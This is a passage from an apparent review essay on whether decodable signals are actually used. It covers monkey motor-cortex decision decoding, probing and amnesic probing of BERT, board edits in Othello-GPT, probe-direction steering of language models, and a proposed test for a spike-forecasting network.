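Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, tested a decoder on two monkeys while they were still deciding. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and answered by reaching for a target. Electrode arrays with 192 channels recorded from two areas of motor cortex, and every 10 milliseconds a linear decoder calculated a decision variable (DV), the logarithm of the odds of one choice against the other. A DV of 3 means the decoder gives the first choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%.

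In the first experiment, the dots disappeared as soon as the DV reached a preset value, and the monkey had to answer at once. Over 5,876 trials, the share of choices that matched the decoder's prediction differed from the predicted probability by an average of only 1.7 percentage points for one monkey and 1.9 for the other.

Peixoto and colleagues also checked how well the stimulus alone predicted the monkeys' choices. The motion on the screen predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average DV for that motion strength and moment in the trial raised these figures by 2 to 3 points. Adding the DV from the trial itself raised them by more than 10 points, so the neurons provided a lot of information about the choice that the stimulus did not.

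Another experiment added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of motion when the DV reached a chosen value. The pulses slightly shifted both the DV and the monkeys' choices, but had less effect when the DV was already large. This suggests that the monkeys had mostly committed to a choice by then.

These experiments changed the picture on the screen rather than stimulating the neurons directly. They are strong evidence that the DV follows the monkey's decision from moment to moment, but motor cortex could be receiving a decision made elsewhere. A direct test would be to stimulate the neurons to move the DV by a known amount and measure whether choices shift as the decoder predicts.

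### Properties that a network keeps without needing them

A researcher who trains a network can ensure that a property is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one on only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help, and the other on an equal-sized set of ordinary sentences. They then probed both networks for tense.

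In one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the network was trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it was trained normally. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on a different task. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both training sets.

They also made an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, where it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. This isn't very surprising, because training doesn't penalise a network for keeping a harmless detail of its input.

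### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the information a probe reads to test whether BERT uses it. They fitted a linear probe to BERT's final word vectors, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict a hidden word.

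Removing a single direction often leaves some information about the decoded variable. Suppose activation A is the sum of a choice signal and some noise, and activation B is the same noise alone. The difference A − B recovers the choice exactly. Removing that direction leaves only A + B, which still contains the choice, plus twice the noise.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

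| Property removed | Probe | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The probe decoded parts of speech and phrase starts about equally well, but removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's score by 24 points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by less than one. BERT might still use phrase starts in earlier layers, since the test altered only the last layer.

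The method works less well for properties with many classes. To remove the grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 820 directions, more than the 768 numbers in each of BERT's vectors. Nothing was left of the vectors, and removing random directions did the same damage. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with a property's importance, but they tested only six properties, too few to establish this.

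### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Adding information is a more demanding test than deleting it, because it should produce a specific change in the model's behavior. In the Othello study described earlier, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the model's activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded a different disc there. They repeated the edit at each later layer, since those layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding their linear probe's "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction to the activations.

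An edit's error count is the number of wrong and missing moves when the model's N most probable moves are compared with the N legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 2.72 errors with no edit. Changing a disc's owner reduced this to 0.12 with the older method and 0.10 with simple addition. Erasing a disc by addition reduced it to 0.02. Random damage to the activations would normally add errors, so it can't easily explain these reductions.

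The model may have other ways to find legal moves besides using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. But editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average.

### Do probe directions steer larger language models?

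These are older results from small models. In 2026 studies of larger language models, the direction that a probe reads was often a poor way to control behaviour.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether language models, like people, gamble differently after a final gain or loss than after one that exists only on paper. A linear probe on the activations of Google's Gemma could distinguish the two situations, including on new kinds of prompt. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the risks Gemma chose.

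*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts) to split the direction of a probe for true and false statements into features. Switching off the features that best matched the probe's direction rarely changed the model's answers. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as the best-matching features did.

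The example with A and B shows one way this can happen. The best probe gives B a negative weight to cancel the noise, although B contains no information about the choice. If the rest of the network reads only A, the part of the push that goes into B has no effect. For this sort of reason, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares probe directions with directions built in other ways for steering a model towards correct answers.

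A decoder can also fail to read an answer that the model goes on to produce. A function vector is a set of activations that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that adding one to a Llama model produced the right capital 88% of the time. But the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations, could read the answer only 5.6% of the time. The vector seems to contain the instruction rather than the answer. A trained probe might have done better, since the logit lens isn't fitted to any labels.

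Adding a probe direction to a model's activations sometimes changes its behavior. For example, it made the Sokoban agent take a different route. Without testing a particular direction, it seems hard to predict whether it will have an effect.

### What "use" could mean for the spike forecaster

Minnick and colleagues take their decoding gain as evidence that the forecaster captures "behaviorally meaningful population dynamics". But the forecaster observes the mouse's choice but doesn't make it, so it could use choice-related activity only to predict spikes.

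Since the readout takes the forecast itself as its input, any choice signal it finds must already affect the forecast. What remains open is whether the signal makes the forecast more accurate. Minnick and colleagues did not test this, but they could adapt amnesic probing to do so:

1. In each session, fit a linear readout of left against right turns to the forecaster's last hidden state, h.
2. Remove the direction that the readout uses. If w is its vector of weights and m is the average hidden state, the new state is h′ = h − w (w · (h − m)) / (w · w).
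3. Repeat both steps until a new readout does no better than chance on held-out trials.
4. Pass the altered states through the rest of the network and measure the Poisson loss on spikes from the last part of the session, which the forecaster did not train on.

If the loss rises more than it does with control directions, the choice signal was helping the forecast. Random directions would be a weak control because most may hardly affect the forecast. A better control would use directions from readouts fitted to another session's responses, which would keep any effect of slow drift.

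The effect on a single neuron could be tiny. In the earlier example, neurons average 0.269 spikes per bin before a left turn and 0.231 before a right turn. Without information about the turn, the best forecast is 0.25 for both, which raises the loss by about 0.0007 per neuron, or 0.1%. Summed over 700 neurons, the rise is 0.5 per bin, which the test could detect with a few hundred bins if the neurons' noise is independent. The test should therefore compare total loss rather than each neuron's correlation.

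A separate run that removes the difference between turning and staying still would show whether movement matters more to the forecast than the direction of the turn. In both runs, it would be hard to remove the signal completely, because readouts trained on so few trials per session would miss some of it. This would be easier in the IBL sessions, which have more trials.

The effect of removing a choice signal also depends on which layer it is removed from. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes networks fitted to brain recordings in which activity outside the choice directions drives the decision. If the forecaster works similarly, its later layers could rebuild a choice signal removed from an early one.

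### Does "representation" require use?

Researchers also disagree about whether to call a signal a representation if nothing uses it. In 2019, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticised an inference they named the decoder's dictum, which holds that if a decoder can read information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue the dictum is false, partly because a decoder can exploit patterns the brain never uses. Ivanova and colleagues cite them for a related warning, that artefacts in the data can often explain a decoder's success. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein consider the inference stronger if the decoder's output also predicts behaviour. The DV in motor cortex meets that standard, though nobody has shown that it causes the choice.

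Others use weaker standards. Pimentel and colleagues treat whatever a probe can learn from a representation as encoded in it. The usability standard from neuroscience falls in between, since it requires only that a downstream neuron *could* read the information. The title of *Representation Without Control* applies the word "representation" to a signal that failed to steer the model, although the paper requires causal control for claims about mechanism.

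The main argument for requiring use is that decodability alone is too broad a standard for representation. If it were enough, the retina would represent objects, and the network in the artificial task would represent the irrelevant letter *c*. Requiring use also helps explain how a representation can be wrong. If a signal for leftward motion leads a monkey to answer "left" when the dots moved right, the signal has misrepresented the dots. If the signal has no such effect on behaviour, it is less clear that the mistake is the monkey's rather than the decoder's.

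On the other hand, a memory that someone never recalls still seems to represent a past event. Use is also hard to establish when other regions can compensate. LIP could fail a strict test of representing a decision only because the rest of the brain adapts well to losing it.

The choice of definition matters little for Othello-GPT, where the board is both decodable and used. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts the edits as confirming that the board representations play a causal role. The definition matters more for the spike forecaster. If decodability is enough, both the predicted rates and the raw spike counts represent the mouse's choice, since a readout of either is well above chance.
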